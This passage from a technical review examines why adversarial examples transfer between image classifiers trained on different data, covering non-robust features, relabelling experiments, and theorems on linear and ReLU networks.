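An attacker cannot directly use a source model with no "snake" class to make a picture look like a snake. The researchers fed the source models' images to a target model and recorded the labels it gave. If it tended to label lizards as snakes, they altered a photograph to look more like a lizard to the source models and checked whether the target then labelled it "snake". They used two attacks, one based on the source models' final output and the other on their internal features. Both limited changes to the image to an L∞ norm of 16/255,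 and they attacked only images that the target had classified correctly.

The table gives averages over six target networks for some of the pairs. "Error" is the share of images the target misclassified, and "hit" is the share it misclassified as the intended label.

| Intended label | Class used on the source | Themes | Output attack: error | Output attack: hit | Feature attack: error | Feature attack: hit |
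|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | Similar | 26.3% | 6.2% | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | Similar | 31.6% | 12.3% | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| Beetle | Spider | Similar | 24.5% | 2.5% | 45.9% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Train | Different | 29.5% | 8.1% | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| Fungus | Fruit | Different | 25.5% | 2.2% | 51.7% | 5.6% |

The error rates alone are hard to interpret. The output attack caused errors in 24% to 32% of images for every pair the researchers chose, which looks more like general damage from a large perturbation than a weakness tied to particular classes. The hit rates are better evidence. If the target's errors were spread evenly across its 14 wrong labels, an error rate of 75.8% would produce a hit rate of about 5%, but the observed hit rate for large vehicles was 65.3%.

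Chance patterns in a shared training sample cannot explain this transfer, because the models had no images or classes in common. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that related classes share shapes and textures, such as the scales of lizards and snakes. The best results were also lower when the themes differed, which is expected if the attack depended on patterns common to both sets. But the researchers picked the pairs with the strongest links between classes, and even some of those gave very few successful attacks, so the results show that such transfer is possible but not that it is typical.

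The team also used networks trained on ImageNet to attack networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes. The feature attack caused errors in at least 75% of images for all twenty pairs they tried. Using ImageNet's "mountain tent" class, they made the target network classify 59.5% of images as "campsite".

### A few images account for much of the transfer

A transfer rate of 30% could mean that every adversarial example fools 30% of models, or that 30% of the examples fool every model and the rest fool none. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) tested individual examples to see how transfer was distributed.

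The researchers trained one source network and 100 target networks on MNIST. The targets differed from the source only in their random starting weights. The researchers made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images, using an attack that moves along the source's decision boundary and so produces changes only just large enough to fool the source. They then counted how many targets each example fooled.

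On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets. Most images produced examples that rarely or never transferred, while a very few produced examples that fooled 80% or more. Transfer depended much more on the original image than on the particular change. Fooling rates had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across all examples, but only 2 points among examples made from the same image. On CIFAR-10, with larger networks and 100 original images, the average fooling rate was 36%, with standard deviations of 45 points across all examples and 19 points among examples made from the same image.

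All the networks had the same training data, so a low average transfer rate under this attack cannot be a sign of weaknesses specific to one training set. It reflects differences between training runs and an attack that moves images barely past the decision boundary. The few images that transfer well may contain a fragile pattern that every network uses, or they may be untidy digits that lie close to every network's boundary. Katzir and Elovici did not test which explanation is correct.

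Their own explanation is that where training examples are sparse, the data barely influence the decision boundary, and the random starting weights determine its position. This randomness would reduce the transfer of adversarial examples between models.

The researchers also made adversarial examples with two source networks that differed only in starting weights, using the same attack settings for both. Across 100 targets, the two versions of an example had the same outcome 80% of the time, mostly because neither fooled the target. Among examples that fooled at least one target, agreement fell to 27%.

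When they tried the MNIST examples on 100 random forests, the average success rate rose from 8% to 74%. Demontis and colleagues had found that forests can be extremely sensitive to small changes in digits. In one tree, an image counted as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and an attack had changed the answer by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A change spread over many pixels is likely to cross some such threshold, whatever model it came from, so the higher rate does not mean the forests had more in common with the source network than other networks did. The forests' results had a correlation of only 0.24 with the networks' results.

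### Changing the data but not the architecture

The most useful way to separate the two explanations would be to train pairs of identical networks on random samples of equal size and vary how many examples the samples share. If weakness is partly sample-specific, adversarial examples should transfer between the networks more often as the overlap grows. Pairs trained on the same sample would control for differences between runs. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, although several have changed the training data in other ways.

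The closest later experiment is in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, which compares 60 detectors built from six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. With the other properties matched, the success rate of one of the two attacks was 19 percentage points higher when detectors shared training data. But the training sets contained different kinds of fake, such as swapped faces or entirely synthetic ones, so the 19-point difference combines the effect of seeing different examples with that of learning a different task.

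An earlier study, *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023), varied the source of the images but kept the task the same. It used photographs from Bing and from Google for three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. Attacks worked much better between networks of the same architecture than between different ones, even when one network had learned from Bing's images and the other from Google's. But the researchers fine-tuned existing networks, so two of the same architecture may have shared their pretraining. That makes the result less convincing as evidence for weaknesses that do not depend on the sample.

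*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) reports that adversarial examples transfer well between models trained on different people's data, but poorly between datasets with different distributions. Shared patterns would produce this result, because people in one dataset provide separate samples of much the same signals. The paper attributes it to models learning similar non-robust features from similar distributions.

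Research on federated learning, in which many users train a common model without pooling their data, bears on the question but does not settle it. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) found no significant difference when the source and target models divided their data among users in different ways. That tests how the data are grouped, not how many examples the models share. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on how far an adversarial example's loss can differ between two users' models. One term depends on how much the users' class proportions differ. As printed, that term is always zero because each user's proportions add up to one, so it makes sense only if the formula adds absolute differences. Even then, it would be zero for two random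 samples with equal proportions, the case that matters here. The users' models also stay close to the common model during training, so they are not independent.

### Other influences on the transfer rate

The size of the perturbation can affect whether adversarial examples seem to come from overfitting or from shared blind spots. At an L2 limit of 1, an attack on an 8 or a 9 tests how closely two models agree near the original image. Demontis and colleagues also used a limit of 5, well above the distance of 2.83 between the closest 4 and 9 in MNIST. A high transfer rate at this limit may be partly due to digits that have become ambiguous. A graph of transfer rates at several limits is more informative than any single rate.

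Transfer rates also depend on what counts as success. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) notes that attacks on ImageNet models transfer far less often when the target must give a chosen wrong label than when any error counts. Katzir and Elovici also measured how often the target gave the same wrong label as the source, which the 2013 results leave out. On MNIST, 8% of the examples caused an error in the target and 2% caused the same error as in the source, so the networks agreed on about a quarter of the errors. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 36% and 23%, so they agreed on nearly two-thirds. If errors fell evenly on the nine wrong labels, the networks would have agreed on one in nine, but errors are uneven because almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0.

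Most of these experiments compare models of the same kind, so the effects of architecture and data are hard to separate. Papernot and colleagues trained their logistic regressions on different images of digits, but logistic regression can produce only flat decision boundaries. That restriction may explain part of the models' 94% agreement, and a more flexible technique might have depended more on the training sample.

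Finally, subsets with no image in common may still contain related images, such as digits by the same writer or photographs of the same object taken moments apart. Models trained on different subsets could then learn the same accidental detail, and a weakness that came from the sample would look like one shared across models. Alecci and colleagues removed an average of 254 duplicates from each of their datasets, but they describe no check for photographs that both Bing and Google had returned. Splitting the data by writer or by original photograph would reduce the problem.

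## Why classifiers trained on independent samples share weaknesses

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between separately trained models. Classifiers trained for the same task learn similar weights, and in a space with many dimensions even good weights can leave inputs close to the decision boundary. For linear classifiers, exact calculations based on this explanation can separate the effects of overfitting from those of the data source, but the explanation is harder to extend to deep networks.

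### How small changes add up

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sign of the total to choose the class. The gradient sign attack changes each input value by a small amount ε, in whichever direction pushes the total the intended way. With n weights of average size m, these changes shift the total by εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography" because the classifier responds to a faint signal that lines up with its weights, even when the image contains much stronger signals.

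"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s in MNIST with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that increased the model's loss raised the error rate to 99%. To a person, the added pattern has no obvious connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

A large number of pixels makes a classifier vulnerable only if its accuracy comes from many weak clues, each of which a tiny change can reverse. Doubling the number of pixels doubles the effect of the attack, but if each new pixel is as informative as the old ones, it also doubles the typical score of a clean image, so the attacker gains nothing.

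The same argument explains why adversarial examples transfer between models. A perturbation raises a second model's loss if it has a positive dot product with that model's gradient, and if it is large enough, it will cause an error. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that neural networks resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. They also suggested that this classifier has nearly the same weights whichever subset of the data it learns from, because learning algorithms generalize. In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow showed pictures of the weights of two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of the 3s and 7s, and the pictures look alike.

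To test the idea on networks, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits to fool a deep maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. They gave these digits to a linear softmax classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only near stored points. When the linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the RBF and maxout networks, the figure was 54.3%. The difference supports the linear account, but agreement with the RBF network was still substantial, so part of it seems to have another source, such as altered digits that resemble one particular wrong digit. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linear behaviour does not explain every shared mistake.

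### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented data. Two classes have centres at μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. Each input is its class centre plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d = 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The label y is 1 or −1. A classifier learns by reversing the sign of every example from the second class and averaging all n examples:

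w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ = μ + u, where |u|² ≈ d/n

Here μ is the shared part of the weights and u is the sample-specific part. As with the gradients c + u earlier, the cosine between the weights of two classifiers trained on independent samples is about

|μ|² / (|μ|² + d/n)

The mean distance from a new input to the boundary, with misclassified inputs counted as negative, is about

|μ|² / √(|μ|² + d/n)

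An attack of length L along the first classifier's weights reduces the mean distance to that classifier's decision boundary by L, and the mean distance to the second's by L times the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. The table gives the results for two sample sizes and for unlimited data.

| | n = 768 | n = 30,000 | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two classifiers' weights | 0.5 | 0.975 | 1 |
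| Accuracy on training examples | 99.8% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy on new examples | 92.1% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| Mean distance to the boundary | 1.41 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Attack of length 2: accuracy of the attacked classifier | 28% | 49% | 50% |
| Attack of length 2: accuracy of the other classifier | 66% | 51% | 50% |
| Attack of length 3: accuracy of the attacked classifier | 6% | 15% | 16% |
| Attack of length 3: accuracy of the other classifier | 47% | 17% | 16% |

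With 768 training examples, the classifiers overfit by almost eight percentage points. An attack of length 2 on the first classifier reduces the second classifier's mean distance from 1.41 to 0.41, and an attack of length 3 reduces it to just below zero. With 30,000 examples, the classifiers hardly overfit, and an attack on one works almost equally well on the other.

Overfitting therefore makes each classifier easier to attack directly but makes attacks transfer less well. It explains only a small part of the vulnerability. Even unlimited data would increase the mean distance to the boundary only from 1.41 to 2, which is small compared with a typical input's length of about 55. A random change of length 2 would usually move an input only about 0.04 towards or away from the boundary.

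If μ is spread evenly over the 3,072 values, each value alone predicts the label correctly 51.4% of the time, and all of them together do so 97.7% of the time. An attacker can cancel the signal by shifting each value by 0.036, about 1/28 of the noise in that value.

In the example, an attack of length 2 moves a typical input to the midpoint between the classes, where even the best possible classifier would have to guess. A person can still recognize an adversarial photograph, however, so it must contain a stronger cue that the classifier does not use.

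### A cue that linear classifiers cannot use

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes two classes of small square images, one with a vertical line and the other with a horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount *a* in the first class and darker by *a* in the second. A person would notice the direction of the line, but a linear classifier cannot separate the classes by direction and has to use the brightness.

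For images of four pixels with a = 0.05, the best linear classifier gets every image right, but its boundary is only 0.1 away from each image. A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can use the direction of the line. It is also perfectly accurate, and its boundary is 0.71 away however small a is. The linear classifier is weak because it relies on a real pattern in the data and cannot use a better one.

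Fawzi and colleagues also prove a limit for linear classifiers in general. If the two classes are equally common and the boundary passes through the origin, the mean distance to the boundary is at most

½ |m₁ − m₂| + 2MR

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two classes, M is the greatest length an input can have and R is the classifier's error rate. The limit holds for any training sample and any training method. If the class averages are close together, every accurate linear classifier is easy to fool. The result does not show that the same perturbation would fool them all, so by itself it explains a common vulnerability but not transfer.

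In the worked example, the first term of the limit is 2, the distance that unlimited data would give. The theorem does not strictly apply there because the length of random noise has no upper bound. Still, no linear classifier with its boundary through the origin could have a mean distance above 2, if the distances of misclassified points count as negative.

They also compared classifiers trained to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST, with every image scaled to length 1. A linear support vector machine fitted its training images less closely than a more flexible one, and was easier to fool. The linear machine had an error rate of 4.8% on training images and 7.0% on test images, and an average perturbation of 0.08 changed its answer. The flexible machine made no errors on its training images and had an error rate of 0.5% on test images, and changing its answer took an average perturbation of 0.32.

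The linear machine could withstand random changes of length 0.97, about twelve times as long as the adversarial ones. In linear classifiers, this ratio provably grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so random noise is a weak control in transfer experiments.

### A theorem about independent samples

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove a result about transfer itself. They consider two linear classifiers with weights w₁ and w₂, each trained on its own sample of n examples from one source. No input is longer than R. The theorem makes three assumptions:

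- Neither weight vector is longer than B.
- The two training procedures are independent.
- Each classifier is right and confident on at least a share 1 − ρ of its own training examples, where "confident" means that the score has the correct sign and a size of at least 1.

Then, with probability at least 1 − 4/n², some set S of training examples has one direction that is adversarial for both classifiers at every example in S. The direction is −y·w\*, where w\* is the weight vector of the linear classifier that separates S by the widest margin. S contains at least

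(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

examples from each sample.

The proof starts from the fact that the second sample is new data for the first classifier. A standard bound on generalization shows that the first classifier gets most of it right, and the same holds the other way round. Removing every example that either classifier gets wrong leaves the set S, which both classifiers separate perfectly. The widest-margin weights are a sum of examples, w\* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, in which no αᵢ is negative. It follows that

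w₁·w\* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ(w₁·xᵢ) > 0

because yᵢ(w₁·xᵢ) is positive whenever the first classifier is right. The same is true of w₂. Moving an example along −y·w\* therefore lowers its score under both classifiers, and a long enough move changes both answers.

The theorem places no useful limit on how long that move has to be. Suppose a training set has two positive examples at (1, 0) and (1, 100) and a negative one at (−1, 0). The widest-margin weights are (1, 0). A classifier with weights (0.01, 1) also gets all three right, but an attacker would have to move the example at (1, 100) more than 10,000 units along the shared direction to change that classifier's answer. Charles and colleagues remark that for any training set, one fixed length is enough for every such classifier and every example. Their proof supports this for at least one example per classifier, but the case above shows that it fails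 for the others.

Any two linear classifiers also share a direction that lowers both their scores, unless their weights point in exactly opposite directions. One such direction is the opposite of the one halfway between their weights. Even if the weights are at right angles, moving an input this way fools both classifiers with a perturbation only 1.41 times as long as a direct attack on one, provided both boundaries are equally far away. The theorem goes further by identifying a direction that depends on the examples and works for every linear classifier that separates them.

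The guaranteed size of S can also be uninformative. In the worked example, it is below zero at both 768 and 30,000 examples, even with R set to the typical input length and the weights scaled as favourably as possible. The two classifiers are nevertheless almost the same at 30,000 examples.

Charles and colleagues also trained 50 linear support vector machines and 50 neural networks, each on 10,000 random MNIST images. Attacks on one classifier often fooled others of the same type. The samples overlapped, because two random draws of 10,000 from the 60,000 training images would have about 1,700 in common.

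Attacks made on the support vector machines fooled the networks only slightly more often than random noise did. This is some evidence against the idea that networks behave like a linear classifier trained on the same data, since the attacks should then have worked on both.

### Extending the result to trained networks

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei, Vardi and colleagues prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. The data form k clusters in d dimensions, and all points in a cluster share a label. The cluster centres are √d from the origin and nearly at right angles to each other. The networks are trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

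Once training makes the loss small enough, the network approaches one of a family of solutions that classify new data accurately. With high probability over the training sample, a single perturbation, with its sign reversed between the classes, fools all these solutions on nearly every input. It points in the direction of the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, so it depends on the data source, not on the sample or the starting weights. If each label has a fixed share of the clusters, the perturbation's length is at most a constant times √(d/k).

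Frei and colleagues build a robust network of the same type, with a separate hidden unit for each cluster, so that only one unit is active near a typical input. An attacker would need a change longer than √d/8 to fool it. The trained networks respond to all k cluster directions at once, so many small changes add up as they do in a linear classifier, and the change needed to fool the network gets shorter as the number of clusters grows.

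This shared weakness occurs without harmful overfitting, but the data alone do not make it inevitable. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied similar clustered data and proved that a network with a polynomial version of the ReLU unit becomes both accurate and robust under gradient flow. *Feature Averaging* (2024) points to a related cause in training, proving that, in its setting, gradient descent gives each hidden unit an average of several useful features instead of one. Both results imply that the learning method or network design partly explains the shared weakness.

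### How close the boundaries are

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how much real models' weaknesses overlap. They searched each test image for as many adversarial directions as possible, all at right angles to each other. On two fully connected MNIST networks, with an L2 limit of 5, they found an average of 44.28 directions per image that fooled the source network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random combinations of an image's directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions around an image, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they lie in isolated pockets.

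Two convolutional networks shared much less. An average of 15.18 directions fooled the source network, and only 2.24 of them transferred to the target network, although random combinations of directions still fooled the target 63% of the time.

The 25 dimensions found for the fully connected networks need not be 25 separate shared weaknesses, because the method finds directions that each partly align with the same gradient. For a linear classifier whose boundary is a distance D away, an attacker with an L2 limit of ε has about (ε/D)² such directions, all of which exploit a single weight vector. The number of directions therefore depends on the attacker's limit as well as on the models. In the worked example with 30,000 training examples, a limit of 5 would give six directions and a limit of 10 would give 25.

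Tramèr and colleagues also compared the boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. Starting from each test image, they moved towards the nearest image of another class, towards an adversarial example, and towards a random input that the model put in another class. In most cases, the boundaries of the two models being compared were closer to each other than the image was to either. The main exception was attacks on the support vector machine, where the boundaries were much further apart.

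In one comparison, an attack was built on one neural network (the source) and tried on another (the target). In the adversarial direction, the source's decision boundary was 1.64 from the input, and the target's distance differed by 0.32 on average. An attack about a fifth longer than the minimum needed to fool the source will therefore often fool the target too. When the target had undergone adversarial training, the difference rose to 0.63, still too small to stop an attack of length 5.

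These measurements show that different kinds of model learn similar boundaries. They do not show whether this holds for models trained on independent samples, because Tramèr and colleagues did not divide the training data between the models.

### An attack that uses no model

The same researchers also made perturbations from the data alone. They subtracted the average 7 in MNIST from the average 3 and moved each image along that difference towards the other class. Each change had an L2 length of 4. The correct digit remained obvious, though a faint "ghost" of the other digit was sometimes visible. The table shows how these changes affected four models trained to tell 3s from 7s.

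| Model | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Quirks of a particular model cannot explain these errors, because the attack was made without using any model. Quirks of the sample probably don't explain them either, because averages over thousands of digits hardly change between large samples. The difference between the averages is a real pattern in the data source, and a moderate change to an image can partly reverse it. A useful control would shift the same images by the same distance along the difference between the averages of two other digits.

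The method also worked on Android apps from the DREBIN malware collection. Changing an average of fewer than ten of each app's 1,000 features reduced accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

Tramèr and colleagues prove a condition under which this attack transfers from the input to a model that first converts the input x into features φ(x) and then applies linear weights w. Let δ be half the difference between the two classes' average features, and let Δ be the cosine between w and δ. They split the effect of an input change r into two parts:

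φ(x + r) − φ(x) = αδ + βδ′

Here δ′ is at right angles to δ and has the same length. If Δ is much larger than the model's error rate and

E(−yα) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · E|β|

where E is the average over the data, then the attack will fool the model on at least some inputs. In other words, the features must preserve enough of the direction between the class averages, without too much movement sideways.

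The proof wrongly assumes that the cosine between w and the sideways direction is at most 1 − Δ, when it can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). For the quadratic model, where Δ was 0.51, the correction raises the factor in front of E|β| from 0.96 to 1.69. The linear model is unaffected because its β is zero. The researchers reported that the quadratic model and the fully connected network met the original condition, but they may not meet the corrected one. The accuracies in the table do not depend on the proof.

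### When models learn different patterns

Two accurate but vulnerable models do not always share adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model on the 3s and 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The sign of their product therefore identified the digit, but only the quadratic model could use products.

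Both models remained easy to fool, the linear one by ordinary gradient attacks and the quadratic one by reversing the signs of the two central pixels. Neither attack worked on the other model, and fooling both required combining the two changes. Both models had the same data with the same fragile patterns, so a pattern becomes a shared blind spot only if both models learn to rely on it.

Models with the same design can also have different weaknesses if the data don't determine how they arrange their features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines models that store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Between models trained from different random seeds, attacks transferred 98% of the time when correlations spanned all the features in the data, 33% when features were correlated only in pairs, and 5% when they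 were uncorrelated. Without correlations, the models arranged their features differently, so an attack that exploited one model's arrangement usually failed on another.

Larger networks can learn similar responses to images while representing those images differently inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares ten ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. Perturbations of the input image worked almost as well on new networks as on those used to make them, but perturbations of the networks' internal layers transferred much less.

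## Training on adversarial perturbations: general patterns and single-model errors

Transfer alone cannot show whether an attack exploits a coverage gap or a fragile pattern that really predicts the label. To tell the two apart, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) added adversarial perturbations to training images, changed the labels to match the perturbations, and tested whether a new network trained on these images could classify ordinary ones. If the perturbations only exploit a gap, the network should learn nothing from them about ordinary images.

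### Features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change δ within ε:

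E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

An invented example shows that such features need not involve overfitting. Suppose each input has two values with independent, normally distributed noise. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second value predicts the class better because its averages are further apart relative to the noise. The best possible classifier uses both values and gets 98.7% of new inputs right, but an attack with an L2 size of 0.2 lowers that to 9.0%. A classifier that ignores the second value gets 84.1% right, and the same attack lowers that to 78.8%. More data would not make the classifier that uses both values safer, because it is already the most accurate one possible.

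A feature can be useful on average and still mislead a network on some images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the adversarially trained network alone on 4.3%. Removing fine detail from the photographs in that 4.3% corrected the ordinary network's answer on 31.8% of them, which suggests that fragile cues had misled it. Some of that recovery may be chance, since any two networks disagree on some images and many small changes can alter a borderline answer.

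### The relabelling experiment

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. It had five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the ordinary training images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign the target class, with an L2 limit of 0.5.
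4. Store the changed image with the target class as its label. A person would see an ordinary photograph of a cat, wrongly labelled.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images, and test it on ordinary test images with correct labels.

With random targets, an image's visible content does not predict its training label. One image in ten keeps its correct label by chance. With fixed targets, the visible content perfectly predicts the training label, but that label is the wrong class. A network that relied on visible content would classify every cat in the test set as a deer and have close to zero accuracy.

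Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, 2021) and Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Experiment | Ordinary training | Random targets | Fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Springer and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 46.8% | 21.9% |
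| Ilyas and colleagues, nine groups of ImageNet classes | 96.6% | 87.9% | 64.4% |
| Springer and colleagues, the same groups at low resolution | 94.8% | 49.2% | 38.3% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks learned something in every case. How much they learned varied widely, even on the same dataset. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups. Unless the researchers balanced the groups, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%.

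Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images, where accuracy was 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones. The networks' success on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't depend on quirks of its long-used test set. When the team made the perturbations against an adversarially trained network instead, accuracy fell to 25.2% for random targets and 5.8% for fixed ones, as expected if that network relied less on patterns that a small change can reverse.

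The effect also occurs in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target version on five collections, with an L∞ limit of 4/255. On new images from the same source, the new networks scored 59.24% for tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% for pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. On test images altered by blur, noise and similar damage, they did only slightly better than guessing, except on the X-rays.

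### Why noise in the sample cannot explain the result

Suppose the first network had overfitted. A certain speckle happened to appear in more of its cat photographs than its dog photographs, and the network learned to treat the speckle as a sign of a cat. An attack aimed at "cat" would then add the speckle, and the new network would learn from the relabelled images that the speckle indicates a cat. But the speckle is no more common in new photographs of cats than in those of dogs, so learning this would not help the new network on the test set. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same team's reply to comments on the experiment, gives a similar argument.

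In the two-value example, a real pattern lets a classifier succeed even with fixed targets. An attack of size 0.2 changes the second value enough to match the other class but barely changes the first. A classifier trained on the relabelled inputs therefore learns the first value backwards and the second correctly. It still gets about 91% of ordinary inputs right because the second value is the better clue. If the second value's link to the class had been accidental, the classifier would have had only the reversed first value to use and would have done worse than guessing.

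The experiment is also evidence that coverage gaps don't fully explain adversarial examples. If a perturbation only pushed an image into such a gap, there would be no reason to expect it to carry information about ordinary photographs.

The experiment cannot measure how much of the vulnerability comes from general patterns. If a perturbation contained one general pattern and ten accidental ones, the new network could still learn the general one, so an accuracy of 63.3% does not mean that general patterns cause 63.3% of adversarial examples.

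The same logic answers an objection to the definition of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition "vacuous" because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on natural data. A detector for cat ears, for instance, becomes non-robust if we add a term that is zero on every real photograph but changes wildly elsewhere. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition admits such features. But an attack on one would change only the added term, not the ears. With fixed targets, a network trained on the results would learn to associate cat ears with the label "deer" and would fail on ordinary images. The networks in the experiment succeeded on ordinary images, which shows that some of the patterns are useful in their own right.

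### Leaks and copying

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected that some robust signal might leak into the random-target data. For example, a feature might have the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker might be able to shift it by only 0.1. Random relabelling makes the feature's average zero for both labels. The attack then raises the average to 0.1 in images labelled "cat" and lowers it to −0.1 in those labelled "dog". A new network can learn from this small but consistent difference.

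To estimate the leakage of robust features, Goh took the ten linear features of a robust linear classifier and trained a linear model on those features alone. It scored 23.5% on ordinary test images with random targets and 6.81% with fixed targets. The matching CIFAR-10 accuracy for random targets is 63.3%, so these ten features could account for about a quarter of the improvement over guessing. Goh compared the 23.5% with 88% instead, but that is the ImageNet result. He called his estimate a weak lower bound because a deeper robust network might find more robust features. But he required robustness only to L2 changes of 0.25, half the size of the perturbations in the data, so some of his features might not count as robust at the larger size.

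The original team replied that they had designed the fixed-target version to address this problem. In the cat-and-dog example, swapping the labels gives images labelled "cat" an average robust-feature value of −1, and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. The robust feature still corresponds to the wrong class, so any accuracy above chance must come from something else. Goh agreed that the fixed-target result was better supported. His objection does apply to the medical experiment, because Mouton and colleagues used only random targets.

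Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was copying the first one. A network trained on enough of another network's answers, even wrong ones, may learn how the other classifies. Engstrom and colleagues replied that networks of other designs also learned from the data, so the perturbations could not simply have encoded the first network's weights. The new network could have copied the first one's features instead, but then it would do well on new images only if those features were predictive, which was the original claim.

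### Which architectures learn from the perturbations

Ilyas and colleagues used the fixed-target data to connect non-robust features with transfer. They trained five architectures on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. They also trained each architecture on ordinary images and measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 transferred to it. Architectures that learned more from the perturbed images were also fooled more often by transferred attacks. The relationship also held when the team counted only errors that matched the attacker's target.

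This supports the idea that attacks transfer when two networks use the same fragile patterns. But the experiment covered only five architectures, and one that resembles ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for other reasons. The team expected networks trained on independent samples to share these patterns too, but only the architecture varied here. All the ordinary networks learned from the same CIFAR-10 training set, so chance patterns in that set could have contributed to the transfer rates.

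### An attack that fools only one network

Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples can also exploit errors peculiar to one network. He trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the target and ten more from different random starting weights. His attack looks for a change to an image x, with true label y and target label t, that minimizes

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten other networks

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the ten networks fᵢ predicting the correct one. The attack is otherwise ordinary PGD.

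He then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet18 that had not been used in the attack, and repeated the fixed-target relabelling experiment with the same images. In the table, "shifted labels" means that "deer" is the correct answer for a cat, which is what a network would learn from the visible content of the relabelled images.

| Attack | Fools attacked network | Fools new network with same label | After relabelling: accuracy on correct labels | After relabelling: accuracy on shifted labels |
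|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ limit 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 limit 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
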